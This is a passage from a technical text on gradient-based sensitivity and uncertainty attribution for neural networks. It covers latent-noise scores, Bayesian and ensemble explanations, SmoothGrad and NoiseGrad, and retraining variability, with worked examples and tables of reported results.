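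### Four scores that include the noise

- The gradient of the mean output is the rate at which the average of many outputs changes with the input.
- The mean absolute derivative is the average of |∂y/∂xᵢ| over the noise. It gives the typical response of a single output while its noise stays the same.
- The root-mean-square derivative is the square root of the average squared derivative. It also describes single outputs, but gives more weight to draws with large derivatives.
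- The gradient of the standard deviation is the rate at which the spread of the outputs changes with the input.

In the running example y = (x₁ + x₂ε)², the pathwise derivatives at (1, 2) are 2 + 4ε and 2ε + 4ε². Their squares average 20 and 52, so the root-mean-square scores are 4.47 and 7.21. The variance of the output is 4x₁²x₂² + 2x₂⁴, which is 48 at this point. The standard deviation is therefore 6.93, and its gradient is (2.31, 5.77).

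| Score at (1, 2) | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-noise gradient | 2 | 0 |
| Gradient of the mean output | 2 | 4 |
| Mean absolute derivative | 3.58 | 4.06 |
| Root-mean-square derivative | 4.47 | 7.21 |
| Gradient of the standard deviation | 2.31 | 5.77 |

Every score that includes the noise ranks x₂ first here, but in other networks one score can be zero while another is not. If y = x + z and z does not depend on x, the derivative of y with respect to x is 1 in every draw, but the standard deviation of y does not change with x. If y = xz and z has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the gradient of the mean output is 0, but the root-mean-square derivative is 1. For positive x, the gradient of the standard deviation is also 1.

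The standard deviation of the pathwise derivative does not measure how fast the output's standard deviation changes with an input. For x₁ in the running example, the pathwise derivative has a standard deviation of 4, while the output's standard deviation grows at a rate of 2.31.

The right sensitivity score depends on the decision. In the earlier power plant example, the output at 20 °C has a mean of 454 megawatts and a standard deviation of 2.4, and each degree of warming lowers the mean by 1.8 and raises the standard deviation by 0.6. An operator who sells whatever the plant produces cares mostly about the mean, but one who must promise an amount in advance might promise the mean minus two standard deviations. That amount is 449.2 megawatts at 20 °C and falls by 3.0 megawatts per degree of warming.

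The gradients of the mean and the standard deviation are the same for every valid formula that turns noise into z, but the mean absolute and root-mean-square derivatives depend on the formula. With the rotated noise from the earlier example, where θ = x₁ − 1, the root-mean-square score of x₁ rises from 4.47 to 10 while the score of x₂ stays at 7.21. x₁ therefore now ranks above x₂, even though the distribution of the outputs is unchanged.

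### The mean squared derivative of a latent variable

For the latent variable itself, the root-mean-square score has a simple formula. The pathwise derivative of z = μ(x) + σ(x)ε is ∂μ/∂xᵢ + ε ∂σ/∂xᵢ. Its square contains a term in ε, which averages 0, and a term in ε², which averages (∂σ/∂xᵢ)². So

E[(∂z/∂xᵢ)²] = (∂μ/∂xᵢ)² + (∂σ/∂xᵢ)².

Setting the noise to zero keeps only the first term. In the plant example, the sum is 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.025, and its square root is 0.158. The decoder multiplies this by 12 to give 1.90 megawatts per degree, compared with 1.8 at zero noise. In the running example, both inputs score 1 for z, but x₂ scores higher for y. A draw with large noise increases the effect of x₂ on z, and it usually also lands where the decoder is steeper, because the decoder squares z.

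Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg (2017), in *Latent Space Oddity*, derived the same kind of sum to measure distances between points in the latent space of a variational autoencoder. In their setting, the noise is in the decoder's output, μ(z) + σ(z)ε, and the derivative is with respect to z. They measure distances with the matrix JᵀJ, where J is the decoder's Jacobian. The average of this matrix over the noise is J_μᵀJ_μ + J_σᵀJ_σ, where J_μ and J_σ are the Jacobians of the mean and the standard deviation.

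Arvanitidis and colleagues also found that the second term is unreliable away from the data, because training fits the network for σ only where there are data and leaves its values and slopes elsewhere arbitrary. They replaced this network with one whose variance grows with distance from the data. They also noticed that public code for these models commonly fixes the decoder's variance at 1, which makes the second term zero everywhere.

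The result also depends on when the averaging happens. *Geodesic Clustering in Deep Generative Models* (2018) argues for averaging as late as possible when measuring how much the decoder stretches a small region of latent space. This measurement requires the square root of the determinant of JᵀJ, and earlier work averaged JᵀJ before taking the determinant and the root. With one input and one output, averaging late gives the mean absolute derivative instead of the root-mean-square derivative that early averaging gives.

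### Estimating the scores from random draws

Most networks have no exact formula for these averages, so analysts estimate them from random draws, which is called Monte Carlo estimation. For the gradient of the mean, the computer runs the network on N draws, averages the outputs and backpropagates from the average. The gradient of the standard deviation works the same way, starting from the standard deviation s of the N outputs. The result is

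∂s/∂xᵢ = Cov(y, ∂y/∂xᵢ) / s,

where Cov is the covariance over the draws. Raising an input therefore widens the spread if its derivative tends to be higher in draws with high outputs. The mean absolute and root-mean-square scores need a separate gradient for each draw, because the absolute value or square comes before the average.

The standard error of an average over N draws is the standard deviation of a single draw divided by √N. In the running example, the derivatives have standard deviations of 4 and 6, so 100 draws give estimates of 2 ± 0.4 and 4 ± 0.6 for the gradient of the mean. Halving these errors takes 400 draws. The root-mean-square score of x₂ is harder to estimate because a few extreme draws dominate the mean of the squares, and its standard error with 100 draws is about 1.2.

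The analyst should use the same draws for all inputs, so that chance errors partly cancel when comparing them. Backpropagation does this automatically, because each pass computes the derivatives for every input. With 100 shared draws, the gap between the two derivatives in the example has a standard error of 0.60, compared with 0.72 for separate draws. With only 36 shared draws, the standard error is 1 and the true gap is 2, so one or two runs in a hundred would rank the inputs wrongly.

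The ranking of inputs also needs error bars. One way to get them is to resample the N gradients with replacement many times, recompute the ranking each time, and report how often each input takes each place. These error bars shrink as N grows because they cover only the error from using a limited number of draws. They do not measure how much the derivative varies between draws, which is a property of the network and does not depend on N.

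Taking the absolute value of a noisy estimate also pushes small scores upwards. If an input has no effect on the mean output but its derivative has a standard deviation of 4, an estimate from 100 draws will give it an average score of about 0.32 instead of 0. Many of the inputs with small positive scores may therefore have no effect on the mean output.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

*Sensitivity Analysis for Predictive Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) applies these ideas to a network with two sources of randomness. The first is a latent variable z, an extra input that represents influences missing from the data. The second is the weights, which in a Bayesian neural network have a probability distribution instead of fixed values. This distribution typically narrows as the amount of training data grows.

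Uncertainty that comes from the weights is epistemic, which means that more data can reduce it. Uncertainty that comes from z is aleatoric, and more records of the same kind will not remove it. The law of total variance separates the two:

Var(y) = Var_W(E_z[y | W]) + E_W[Var_z(y | W)].

The first term, which is epistemic, measures how much the output averaged over z varies across sets of weights W. The second term, which is aleatoric, is the variance due to z for each set of weights, averaged over those sets.

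For example, suppose two sets of weights are equally plausible for the power plant. One predicts 450 megawatts with a standard deviation of 3, and the other predicts 458 with a standard deviation of 5. The epistemic variance is 4² = 16 and the aleatoric variance is (9 + 25)/2 = 17, so the total is 33.

Depeweg and colleagues take the square root of each part, so that both have the units of the output, and differentiate. This gives three indices for each input:

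- the sensitivity of the mean output
- the sensitivity of the epistemic standard deviation
- the sensitivity of the aleatoric standard deviation.

Each index is the average absolute derivative over the test points. Suppose one degree of warming changes the two predictions in the example to 448.2 and 456.6 megawatts and raises both standard deviations by 0.1. The mean then falls by 1.6 megawatts, the epistemic standard deviation rises by 0.2, and the aleatoric standard deviation rises by about 0.1.

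To estimate the indices, Depeweg and colleagues drew 200 sets of weights and, for each set, 200 values of z, so each test point required 40,000 runs of the network. They repeated each experiment five times and reported the averages with standard errors.

The epistemic estimate still contains a little aleatoric noise, because an average over 200 values of z is not exact. In the plant example, this adds a negligible 17/200 = 0.085 to an epistemic variance of 16. But if the true epistemic variance were only 0.01, most of the estimate would be aleatoric noise, and the epistemic index could pick out an input that affects only the aleatoric part. Using the same 200 values of z for every set of weights would reduce this error.

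#### A function with a hidden influence

Depeweg and colleagues first tested the indices on 500 points from a function they knew:

y = 7 sin(x₁) + 3|cos(x₂/2)|ε.

x₁ sets the average output and x₂ sets only the amount of noise. The zero-noise output and the mean output are both 7 sin(x₁), so x₂ gets a score of zero from either gradient. But x₂ matters a great deal to anyone who relies on a single output. At x₂ = 0 the noise has a standard deviation of 3, and at x₂ = π it has none.

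The aleatoric index correctly picked out x₂, and the epistemic index picked out x₁. The distribution of the training data helps explain the second result. The values of x₁ came from an exponential distribution starting at −4, so the network had little data above 2, only about 5% of the total. The root-mean-square derivative would also have detected x₂, but it would not have shown that x₂ influenced the noise rather than the mean.

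The aleatoric index still measures sensitivity, not contribution. The standard deviation of the noise is greatest at x₂ = 0, but its slope there is zero, so an analyst who looked only at that point would conclude that x₂ has no effect on the uncertainty. Averaging over the test points avoids this mistake here because the slope is nonzero at most of them.

#### The power plant and the naval engine

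The study then covered eight public datasets, including the power plant records. Temperature and air pressure had the highest aleatoric indices for the plant's output. Depeweg and colleagues suggest that the four readings give only limited information about the combustion process, which temperature and pressure influence in complicated ways. This is plausible, but they did not test it by adding measurements. The effects were fairly small, with the plant's uncertainty indices plotted on a scale up to 0.2, compared with 1.0 for the mean.

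They recommend different responses to the two kinds of sensitivity. If an input has a high aleatoric index, it may interact with something unmeasured, so the modeller could look for related variables to record. If it has a high epistemic index, operators may need to monitor it and keep it in the range where the model's epistemic uncertainty is low.

The balance between the two kinds of uncertainty also depends on the network. A network too simple for the data tends to treat real patterns as noise, which raises aleatoric uncertainty, while one that overfits has too much epistemic uncertainty and too little aleatoric. To limit this problem, Depeweg and colleagues chose the number of hidden units for each dataset based on how well the network predicted test data.

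In the naval dataset, the task is to predict how far the compressor of a ship's gas turbine has decayed. Two of the 16 inputs, the temperature and pressure of the air entering the compressor, were constant across all records. They had little effect on the mean prediction but high epistemic indices. Depeweg and colleagues explain that the network had learned no influence for these inputs because they never varied, so any change in them would make its predictions highly uncertain.

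This result shows an advantage of ranking inputs by the sensitivity of both the mean and the spread. An analyst who saw only the sensitivity of the mean might conclude that air temperature does not affect a turbine, when the data contain no evidence either way.

However, the explanation does not fully account for a high derivative. Suppose the modeller has shifted the input so that its constant value is 0, and its weights are equally likely to be positive or negative. Raising or lowering the input by the same amount then increases the epistemic uncertainty equally, so the uncertainty is lowest at the constant value and its slope there is zero. A high index must come from something else, such as an input that was not centred, weights that did not average zero, or sampling error, which the absolute value makes positive. Changing the input by a realistic amount and recomputing the uncertainty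 would be a more direct test than differentiating.

#### Combining the mean and the variance

*Understanding Deep Neural Networks Through Input Uncertainties* (2018) puts both kinds of effect into one score. Its networks assume a small variance for each input and calculate the resulting mean ŷ and variance β of the prediction layer by layer, without sampling. The score is

(xᵢ ∂ŷ/∂xᵢ)² + (xᵢ ∂β/∂xᵢ)².

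The ranking of inputs by this sum depends on the units of the output. Changing megawatts to kilowatts multiplies the first term by a million and the second by a trillion, so an input that mainly affects the variance could move from last place to first. Using the standard deviation instead of the variance would keep the ranking the same, because both terms would scale by the same factor.

Combining an input's effects on the average output and on its spread into one score can also hide one of the effects. In a dataset on household energy use, two of the 29 inputs were random numbers, and the combined score correctly ranked them low. But predictions for high energy use had large variances, and a separate analysis of the uncertainty traced these to the two random inputs. Retraining without them reduced the variances significantly.

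### Attributing a classifier's uncertainty

The usual measure of uncertainty for a classifier is the entropy of its class probabilities,

H = −Σ p_c ln p_c.

The entropy H of a classifier's output is 0 when one class has a probability of 1, and ln 2 = 0.69 when two classes each have a probability of 0.5. Backpropagation can differentiate the entropy like any other output, but the derivative is a poor guide to which inputs cause the uncertainty. With two classes whose scores differ by a, the derivative of H with respect to a is −a·p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the favoured class. This derivative is 0 when a = 0, so every input has a sensitivity of zero when the classifier is most uncertain.

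Most researchers in this area therefore look for contributions to the uncertainty, which they call uncertainty attributions.

#### Starting from a confident image

Perez, Skalski and colleagues (2021) adapted integrated gradients to entropy in *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models*. The usual black baseline assigns zero attribution to black pixels. It also makes attributions noisy, because the images between it and the photograph look like nothing in the training data.

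Their method uses a variational autoencoder to construct a better baseline and path:

1. Search the latent space for an image that resembles the original and belongs to the same predicted class, but has almost no uncertainty. This is the baseline.
2. Find the latent point whose decoded image best matches the original.
3. Draw a straight line between the two latent points and decode it into a series of realistic images.
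4. Add up each pixel's contribution to the change in entropy along the series, with a short final step from the decoded image to the original.

The baseline has almost no entropy, so the contributions add up to nearly all the entropy of the original image. The network under study is an ordinary classifier, and the autoencoder is only a tool.

Perez and colleagues tested the attributions by blurring the highest-scoring pixels and measuring the best reduction in entropy. For a classifier that detects smiles, blurring 5% of the image by information content gave these reductions:

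| Method | Reduction in entropy |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, ordinary baseline | 7.6% |
| Integrated gradients, black and white baselines | 14.9% |
| Integrated gradients, confident baseline | 17.6% |
| Full method, with the path through latent space | 31.8% |

On handwritten digits, the confident baseline alone did as well as the full method, with reductions of 87.2% and 86.6% respectively. A better baseline was therefore enough for simple images, while the path mattered for faces. The results depend heavily on blur strength, as Perez and colleagues acknowledge, because strong blurring creates unfamiliar images that can make a classifier uncertain.

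#### Passing the uncertainty backwards

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning*, wanted a faster method that needed no second model. They trained five networks from different random starting weights and split the entropy of their averaged probabilities into two parts. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual networks, and the epistemic part is the rest.

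If two networks both give a class a probability of 0.5, the total entropy is 0.69 and all of it is aleatoric. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, the total is the same, but the aleatoric part is 0.33 and the epistemic part is 0.37, because the networks' predictions differ.

Their method, UA-Backprop, divides the uncertainty among the class probabilities, then among the class scores, and finally among the pixels. At each stage it rescales the shares so that they add up to the whole. Wang and colleagues did this partly because plain gradients of the uncertainty were often tiny and gave scattered maps. The rescaling guarantees that the contributions add up to the uncertainty, so the matching total is not evidence that the method attributes the uncertainty to the right pixels.

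In a blurring test on four image datasets, UA-Backprop reduced epistemic uncertainty by 60.7% on average, compared with 54.1% for the plain gradient. In a second test, Wang and colleagues replaced a known 10-by-10 patch of an image with the same area of another image, then checked whether the highest-scoring square matched the patch. The overlap, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area, averaged 0.311 for UA-Backprop and 0.169 for the plain gradient.

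Much of that improvement may come from FullGrad, an existing technique that adds the gradients of the network's biases to the gradients of its inputs. UA-Backprop uses FullGrad for the step from class scores to pixels. Applying FullGrad directly to the uncertainty already gave an overlap of 0.289 and a reduction of 57.4%.

#### Disagreement between networks

*Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2024) gives another reason why standard methods do poorly. When the uncertainty is the variance of several networks' predictions, it contains products of those predictions, which involve pairs of inputs. A single derivative per input does not capture these pairwise effects.

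One method explains each network's prediction separately, for example with gradient times input, and then computes the covariance matrix of these explanations. Each diagonal entry shows how much one input's contribution varies across the networks, and each off-diagonal entry shows how the contributions of two inputs vary together. If the contributions in each explanation add up to that network's prediction, the entries of the matrix add up to the variance of the predictions.

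Suppose one network gives two inputs contributions of 3 and −1, and another gives them 1 and 1. Both networks predict 2, so the variance of the prediction is 0. In the covariance matrix of the contributions, the diagonal entries are 1 and 1, but the two off-diagonal entries are −1 each and cancel them. A ranking based only on the diagonal would attribute uncertainty to both inputs even though the two predictions are the same.

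The diagonal version nevertheless did best in tests. Bley and colleagues used ten networks on each of seven datasets, removed inputs in order of their scores, and recorded how quickly the variance fell. On this measure, where lower is better, the diagonal version with layer-wise relevance propagation averaged 0.269, while the derivative of the variance did worst, at 0.482. They suggest that interactions are hard to divide between inputs and become unreliable as the test removes more inputs.

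The test favours contributions because it removes inputs instead of changing them slightly. The poor result for derivatives shows that they are a bad way to choose which inputs to remove, but not that they are inaccurate for small changes. The gain from including covariances was also modest. Ordinary layer-wise relevance propagation, applied to the variance without covariances, scored 0.288.

Bley and colleagues also tested a case similar to the constant inputs in the naval data. They trained five networks to classify faces as male or female without any pictures of people wearing glasses. On new pictures with glasses, the method attributed much of the uncertainty to the glasses, and this share fell after further training on pictures of people wearing them.

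#### Recent methods and how to judge them

Several newer methods avoid differentiating the uncertainty of a whole ensemble. A 2025 method by Iversen and colleagues, described in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026), adds an output for the aleatoric variance to a trained network, then applies ordinary attribution methods to that output. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) measures uncertainty by how badly a model reconstructs the patient's data, so the reconstruction errors of the individual inputs explain the uncertainty. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) uses Shapley values to attribute the entropy of several outputs together, including the dependence between them.

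Schiller and colleagues compared ways of evaluating uncertainty attributions, using the diagonal method of Bley and colleagues. They created the variation between predictions by randomly switching off parts of a single network. They repeated the analysis with new random seeds and measured how well the rankings of the inputs agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

On a wine dataset with 11 inputs, the agreement was about 0.97 for integrated gradients and gradient times input, but only about 0.01 for a version of SHAP that estimates Shapley values by random sampling. SHAP's sampling noise varied between predictions, and the method counted this noise as uncertainty in the network. The cosine similarity between the lists of scores was still 0.96 for SHAP. Variances are never negative, so two lists can have a high cosine similarity even if their rankings are unrelated.

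SHAP's rankings were almost random from run to run, yet its scores on the removal test, which Bley and colleagues had relied on, were only about 5% to 10% worse than those of the gradient methods. Small differences in removal or blurring tests are therefore weak evidence that one attribution method is better than another. Repeating the ranking with several seeds is an easy way to detect unstable rankings, although even a perfectly repeatable ranking can be wrong.

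## Explanations under random weights and random inputs

Gradients can vary for reasons other than latent noise. An analyst can also add random noise to the inputs, draw the network's weights at random, or retrain the network from different random starts. Each method gives a set of gradients for the same input. Researchers average these gradients in much the same way, but the averages describe different functions.

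### Noise added to the inputs

Saliency maps of image classifiers often look speckled, partly because the derivative can fluctuate sharply between almost identical images. *SmoothGrad* (2017) introduced a simple remedy of the same name. The computer makes many copies of the image, adds a little random noise to each, computes a map for every copy and averages the maps. If ξ is a vector of independent normal variables with standard deviation 1, and τ is the noise level, the score is

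SGᵢ(x) = average over ξ of ∂f/∂xᵢ(x + τξ).

This average is the exact gradient of a smoothed function f̃, where f̃(x) is the average of f(x + τξ) over the noise ξ. As with latent noise, differentiating and averaging can be done in either order, so SGᵢ is the derivative of f̃ with respect to xᵢ. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) gives a proof. Sarpong and Commey point out that the result holds only for signed derivatives. If the analyst takes absolute values before averaging, the scores are no longer the gradient of f̃.

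The difference can change a ranking. The earlier hand-worked network, y = 3·max(0, x₁ − x₂) + 0.5·max(0, x₂), has these scores at (1, 2) with τ = 1:

| Score at (1, 2) | x₁ | x₂ | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | 0.5 | x₂ |
| Average of signed derivatives | 0.72 | −0.23 | x₁ |
| Average of absolute derivatives | 0.72 | 0.99 | x₂ |

The noise puts x₁ above x₂ in 24% of the copies, where the first unit switches on and adds slopes of 3 for x₁ and −3 for x₂. The derivative with respect to x₂ is therefore negative in some copies and positive in others, so the signed values partly cancel while the absolute values add up. Taking the absolute value after averaging is harmless because the score is then the size of a real gradient. Publications differ on whether they take the absolute value before or after averaging, so readers cannot tell from the name "SmoothGrad" alone which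 score a map contains.

*Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) argues that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient. It describes the result as the plain gradient plus a series of higher-order derivatives multiplied by powers of the noise level. For a smooth function, this description is compatible with smoothing, because the series is a Taylor expansion of the gradient of f̃. But the series fails for ReLU networks. In the hand-worked network, every higher-order derivative is zero away from the kinks, so the series implies that noise changes nothing, yet noise reversed the ranking.

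The same paper analyses VarGrad, which uses the variance of the derivative over the noisy copies instead of its average. VarGrad measures how much the derivative varies near the input, not how large it is. For example, the derivative of y = 5x is 5 everywhere, so the VarGrad score is 0.

#### Choosing the noise level

According to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021), the usual advice is to set τ to between 10% and 20% of the range between the image's lowest and highest pixel values. For the power plant's temperatures, which span about 35 °C, this would mean noise of 3.5 to 7 °C, far more than the error of any working thermometer.

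Noise this large removes speckle, but Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021) found in *NoiseGrad* that it also pushes many images across the boundary between classes and noticeably lowers the classifier's accuracy. They suspect that SmoothGrad works partly because some noisy copies land near that boundary, where the output is steepest. The hypothesis fits confident classifiers, whose probabilities have almost no gradient at the original image.

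Some noisy copies also fall outside the range of possible inputs. If a pixel is at maximum brightness, half of its noisy values exceed that maximum. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the speckle that remains after smoothing to such samples, and puts their share at about 12.6%.

Formally, SmoothGrad is the reparameterisation trick with a latent variable z = x + τξ, which has the input as its mean and a constant standard deviation. The important difference is how the noise level is set. In a variational autoencoder, training sets σ, which can vary with the input, and the decoder learns to work with noisy values of z. A badly chosen σ makes the model fit its data worse. In SmoothGrad, the analyst picks τ after training, for a network that may never have seen a noisy input, and cannot use data to show that the choice was wrong. In the hand-worked example, this choice changes which input ranks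 first by the signed average, from x₂ when τ is below about 0.51 to x₁ at τ = 1.

Averaging the gradient over latent noise therefore gives the gradient of the model's own mean prediction, whereas SmoothGrad gives the gradient of a function that the analyst constructed and that nobody uses to make predictions. SmoothGrad can still be useful, for example to an operator who wants to know how the plant model behaves on days roughly like today. The report should then include the noise level, because it determines how much those days differ from today.

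### Random weights

A trained network has one set of weights, but many other sets would fit the same data about as well. A Bayesian neural network represents these alternatives with a distribution over weights, called the posterior. Each draw from the posterior gives a slightly different network, with its own gradient at the same input. This variation in the gradient is epistemic, whereas the variation from latent noise is aleatoric.

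In *BayesGrad*, Akita, Nakago and colleagues (2018) averaged the size of the gradient over weights drawn from the posterior, which they approximated with dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of the network. Their networks predict properties of molecules, and they argue that adding noise to these inputs makes little sense because a slightly altered description of an atom no longer corresponds to any real atom.

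BayesGrad was tested on 30 networks, each trained on a different set of 1,000 molecules to detect pyridine, a ring of five carbon atoms and one nitrogen atom. The test measured whether the atoms in the ring received the highest scores. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the plain gradient averaged 0.506, SmoothGrad 0.514 and BayesGrad 0.544. The standard deviation across the networks was 0.044 for the plain gradient and 0.019 for BayesGrad, so BayesGrad was more consistent as well as slightly more accurate. Adding input noise to BayesGrad did not improve the average, which was 0.536.

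Bykov, Hedström and colleagues propose a cruder method, NoiseGrad, which multiplies every weight by a random number with mean 1 and averages the resulting explanations. The user raises the noise until the classifier has lost about 5% of its advantage over guessing. For a classifier with ten equally common classes and 90% accuracy, that means stopping when accuracy falls to 86%. In a test on handwritten digits pasted onto unrelated photographs, the share of top-ranked pixels that lay on the digit was 0.73 for the plain gradient, 0.83 for both SmoothGrad and NoiseGrad, and 0.84 for the two combined.

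*Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) treats SmoothGrad and NoiseGrad as the same kind of smoothing, applied to inputs in SmoothGrad and to weights in NoiseGrad. A practical weakness of both is that the noise level is set by a rule of thumb. The spread of NoiseGrad's gradients is therefore not a reliable measure of the uncertainty that remains given the data.

#### Intersection, average and union

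Averaging a set of explanations discards most of the information in it. In *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2021) keep the whole distribution and summarise each pixel's scores over the sampled networks in three ways: the 5th percentile (the "intersection"), the mean (the "average") and the 95th percentile (the "union").

Suppose one pixel scores 0.6 in all 100 sampled networks, while another scores 5 in ten of them and 0 in the rest. Their averages are similar, 0.6 and 0.5. But the first pixel's intersection and union scores are both 0.6, while the second has an intersection score of 0 and a union score of 5. A high intersection score means that the pixel scores high in nearly every plausible network, whereas a high union score requires that in only a few.

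Bykov and colleagues prove that, for plain gradients and integrated gradients, the average of the explanations across sampled networks equals the explanation of the average prediction. The computer can therefore explain one sampled network at a time, which saves memory. As with SmoothGrad, the result fails if the analyst takes absolute values before averaging.

They tested the summaries on 10,000 images of digits on photographic backgrounds, using layer-wise relevance propagation and 100 networks trained from different starting weights:

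| Summary | Chance that a digit pixel outscores a background pixel | Share of positive relevance on the digit |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 16% | 99.99% |
| Average | 50% | 93.6% |
| Union | 88% | 77.4% |

Bykov and colleagues conclude that the union covers more of the object, while the intersection marks few pixels but almost always the right ones. An intersection that merely missed most of the digit would score near 50%, so the score of 16% means that digit pixels tend to have lower 5th percentiles than the background. This is probably because pixel scores vary more between networks on the digit than off it, which lowers the 5th percentile and raises the 95th. The union may therefore locate the digit partly by showing where the networks disagree.

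The intersection's precision also depends on how the analyst approximates the posterior. With a Laplace approximation, which is a normal distribution centred on the trained weights, 78% of the intersection's positive relevance lay on the digit, compared with 85% for the average.

Even when sampled networks agree on an explanation, they may all be relying on a shortcut they learned from the same data. Bykov and colleagues examined a classifier known to recognise horses partly by a watermark on the photographs. The watermark scored high in the intersection, so at least 95% of the sampled networks relied on it.

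Percentiles also don't show which pixels a network uses together. If half the networks recognise a cat by its ears and half by its tail, the union highlights both, although no single network uses both. Bykov and colleagues therefore also group similar maps, and they found seven groups for one picture of trousers.

### Distributions for classifiers already in use

Most networks in use were not built as Bayesian models. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (Chen, Yu and Muttaqi, 2026) adds a distribution of explanations to a trained classifier without retraining it. The classifier identifies faults such as sags (temporary drops) and swells (temporary rises) from the voltage on an electricity grid.

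The Laplace approximation takes the width of its normal distribution from the curvature of the training loss. If changing a weight quickly makes the loss worse, the data determine that weight well and its distribution is narrow. For a single weight, the variance is

1 / (curvature + λ),

where λ is the precision of the prior, which the modeller selects. With λ = 1, a weight with a curvature of 99 has a standard deviation of 0.1. A weight with no curvature has a standard deviation of 1, which comes entirely from the prior. Large networks have many such weights, so the modeller's choice strongly affects the spread.

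Chen and colleagues did not use gradients. They blanked out one cycle of the waveform at a time and recorded how far the probability of the class fell, so their scores are closer to contributions than to sensitivities. They trained the classifier on 11,800 synthetic signals and tested it on 3,000 more, 200 for each of 15 types of disturbance, with 100 draws of the weights per signal. Because the signals were synthetic, they knew exactly when each disturbance began and ended. The table gives the share of the relevance that fell inside the disturbance:

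| Disturbance | Trained weights only | 5th percentile over the draws |
|---|---|---|
| Swell | 0.437 | 0.627 |
| Oscillatory transient | 0.617 | 0.729 |
| Sag | 0.363 | 0.323 |
| Interruption | 0.125 | 0.078 |
| Average of all 15 types | 0.641 | 0.656 |

The benefit depends on the type of disturbance, and the overall gain is small. Eight of the 15 types last for the whole recording, so almost any explanation scores close to 1 on them. The 5th percentile did worse than the trained weights alone on a second measure, the overlap between the highest-ranked moments and the disturbance (0.643 against 0.677).

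It was also less faithful to the classifier. In a test on 150 signals, the correlation between a segment's score and the effect of blanking it out fell from 0.22 to 0.13. This is unsurprising, because the classifier uses only the trained weights, while the percentile summarises 100 other networks. Those networks can behave quite differently from the classifier. The average entropy of the predictions was 0.015 for the classifier but 0.72 after averaging over the Laplace draws, and it rose to 1.21 when Chen and colleagues selected λ by another standard rule. Accuracy stayed above 99% throughout. Averaging over five separately trained networks gave an entropy of only 0.021.

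The spread of the explanations was a poor warning sign too. Chen and colleagues compared 104 stretches of real grid recordings with the synthetic test signals. The real recording had higher prediction entropy in 94% of pairs, but a wider spread of explanations in only 54%, little better than chance.

Sampling all the weights took 27.7 seconds per explanation. Sampling only those in the last layer took 0.11 seconds, about as long as one ordinary explanation, because the computer could reuse the output of the earlier layers. Last-layer sampling is therefore practical for monitoring, but it leaves out uncertainty about the earlier layers.

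Gradients can have error bars of the same kind. In *Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning through Input-skip Latent Binary Bayesian Neural Networks*, Høyheim, Skaaret-Lund and colleagues (2026) train Bayesian ReLU networks that learn which connections to keep. Drawing the weights repeatedly gives a credible interval for each input's derivative, a range that contains the derivative with a stated probability. For the power plant, an interval from −2.3 to −1.3 megawatts per degree would make it clear that the temperature effect is negative. An interval from −0.1 to 0.2 megawatts per millibar, which includes zero, would leave the sign of the pressure effect uncertain. The intervals are probably somewhat too narrow, because Høyheim and colleagues compute them for one selected set of connections and ignore uncertainty about that selection.

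### Retraining the same network

Even a network with no posterior and no latent variable depends on chance. Training starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, so two runs of the same program produce different networks.

In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023) measured how much gradients vary between trained copies of the same network. They trained 30 copies of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on photographs of ten kinds of object. The copies had similar accuracies, between 87.4% and 89.1%. For each photograph, Woerl and colleagues computed the gradient's mean and standard deviation across the networks, then divided the overall size of the mean by that of the standard deviation. A ratio above 1 means that the pattern the networks share is stronger than the variation between them.

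Across three network designs and two image datasets, the ratio for plain gradients was between 0.44 and 0.59, so the variation was roughly twice as large as the common pattern. The differences went beyond fine speckle. For a photograph of a golf ball, the area that a single network highlighted barely overlapped the area highlighted in the average map, although the researchers chose this example for its variability.

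More elaborate methods did not solve the problem. Integrated gradients had ratios of 0.58 to 0.74. Adding SmoothGrad gave ratios of 0.47 to 0.88, so a map can look clean and still depend heavily on the training run. SHAP did worst, at 0.25 to 0.42. Only Grad-CAM exceeded 1, with ratios of up to 3.2 at the last layers, where its maps are coarse.

The random starting weights were only part of the cause. When Woerl and colleagues gave every network the same starting weights and varied only the rest of the training, the ratio rose from 0.69 to only 0.83. In smaller experiments, wider layers made gradients more consistent, while extra depth and nonlinear functions made them less so.

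Averaging the maps across networks reduces the variation by the same square-root rule as averaging over noise draws. Averaging over thirty networks multiplies the ratio by about 5.5, and averaging over fifty multiplies it by about 7, which brings every method well above 1. The worst plain gradients, with a ratio of 0.44, need six networks to reach 1 and about 130 to reach 5.

Whether this variation counts as error depends on what the user wants to explain. An engineer checking one installed network needs that network's gradient, which is exact however much other networks differ. A scientist who uses a network to learn which features of a tissue sample predict a disease needs a result that still holds when the network is retrained. Averaging over runs helps the scientist, but it cannot remove a bias that all runs share, such as one caused by a limitation of the architecture.

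### Telling the sources apart

All four kinds of randomness can occur in the same analysis. The table assumes that the analyst averages signed gradients.

| Source | What sets its size | What the average explains | What the spread tells the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent noise | Training, through σ | The model's mean output | How much the response differs between single outputs |
| Input noise | The analyst | The network blurred over nearby inputs | How unstable the gradient is around this input |
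| Posterior over weights | The data, the prior and the approximation | The prediction averaged over plausible weights | Which scores the data leave uncertain |
| Retraining | The training procedure and the architecture | The average prediction of many training runs | How far a ranking depends on one run |

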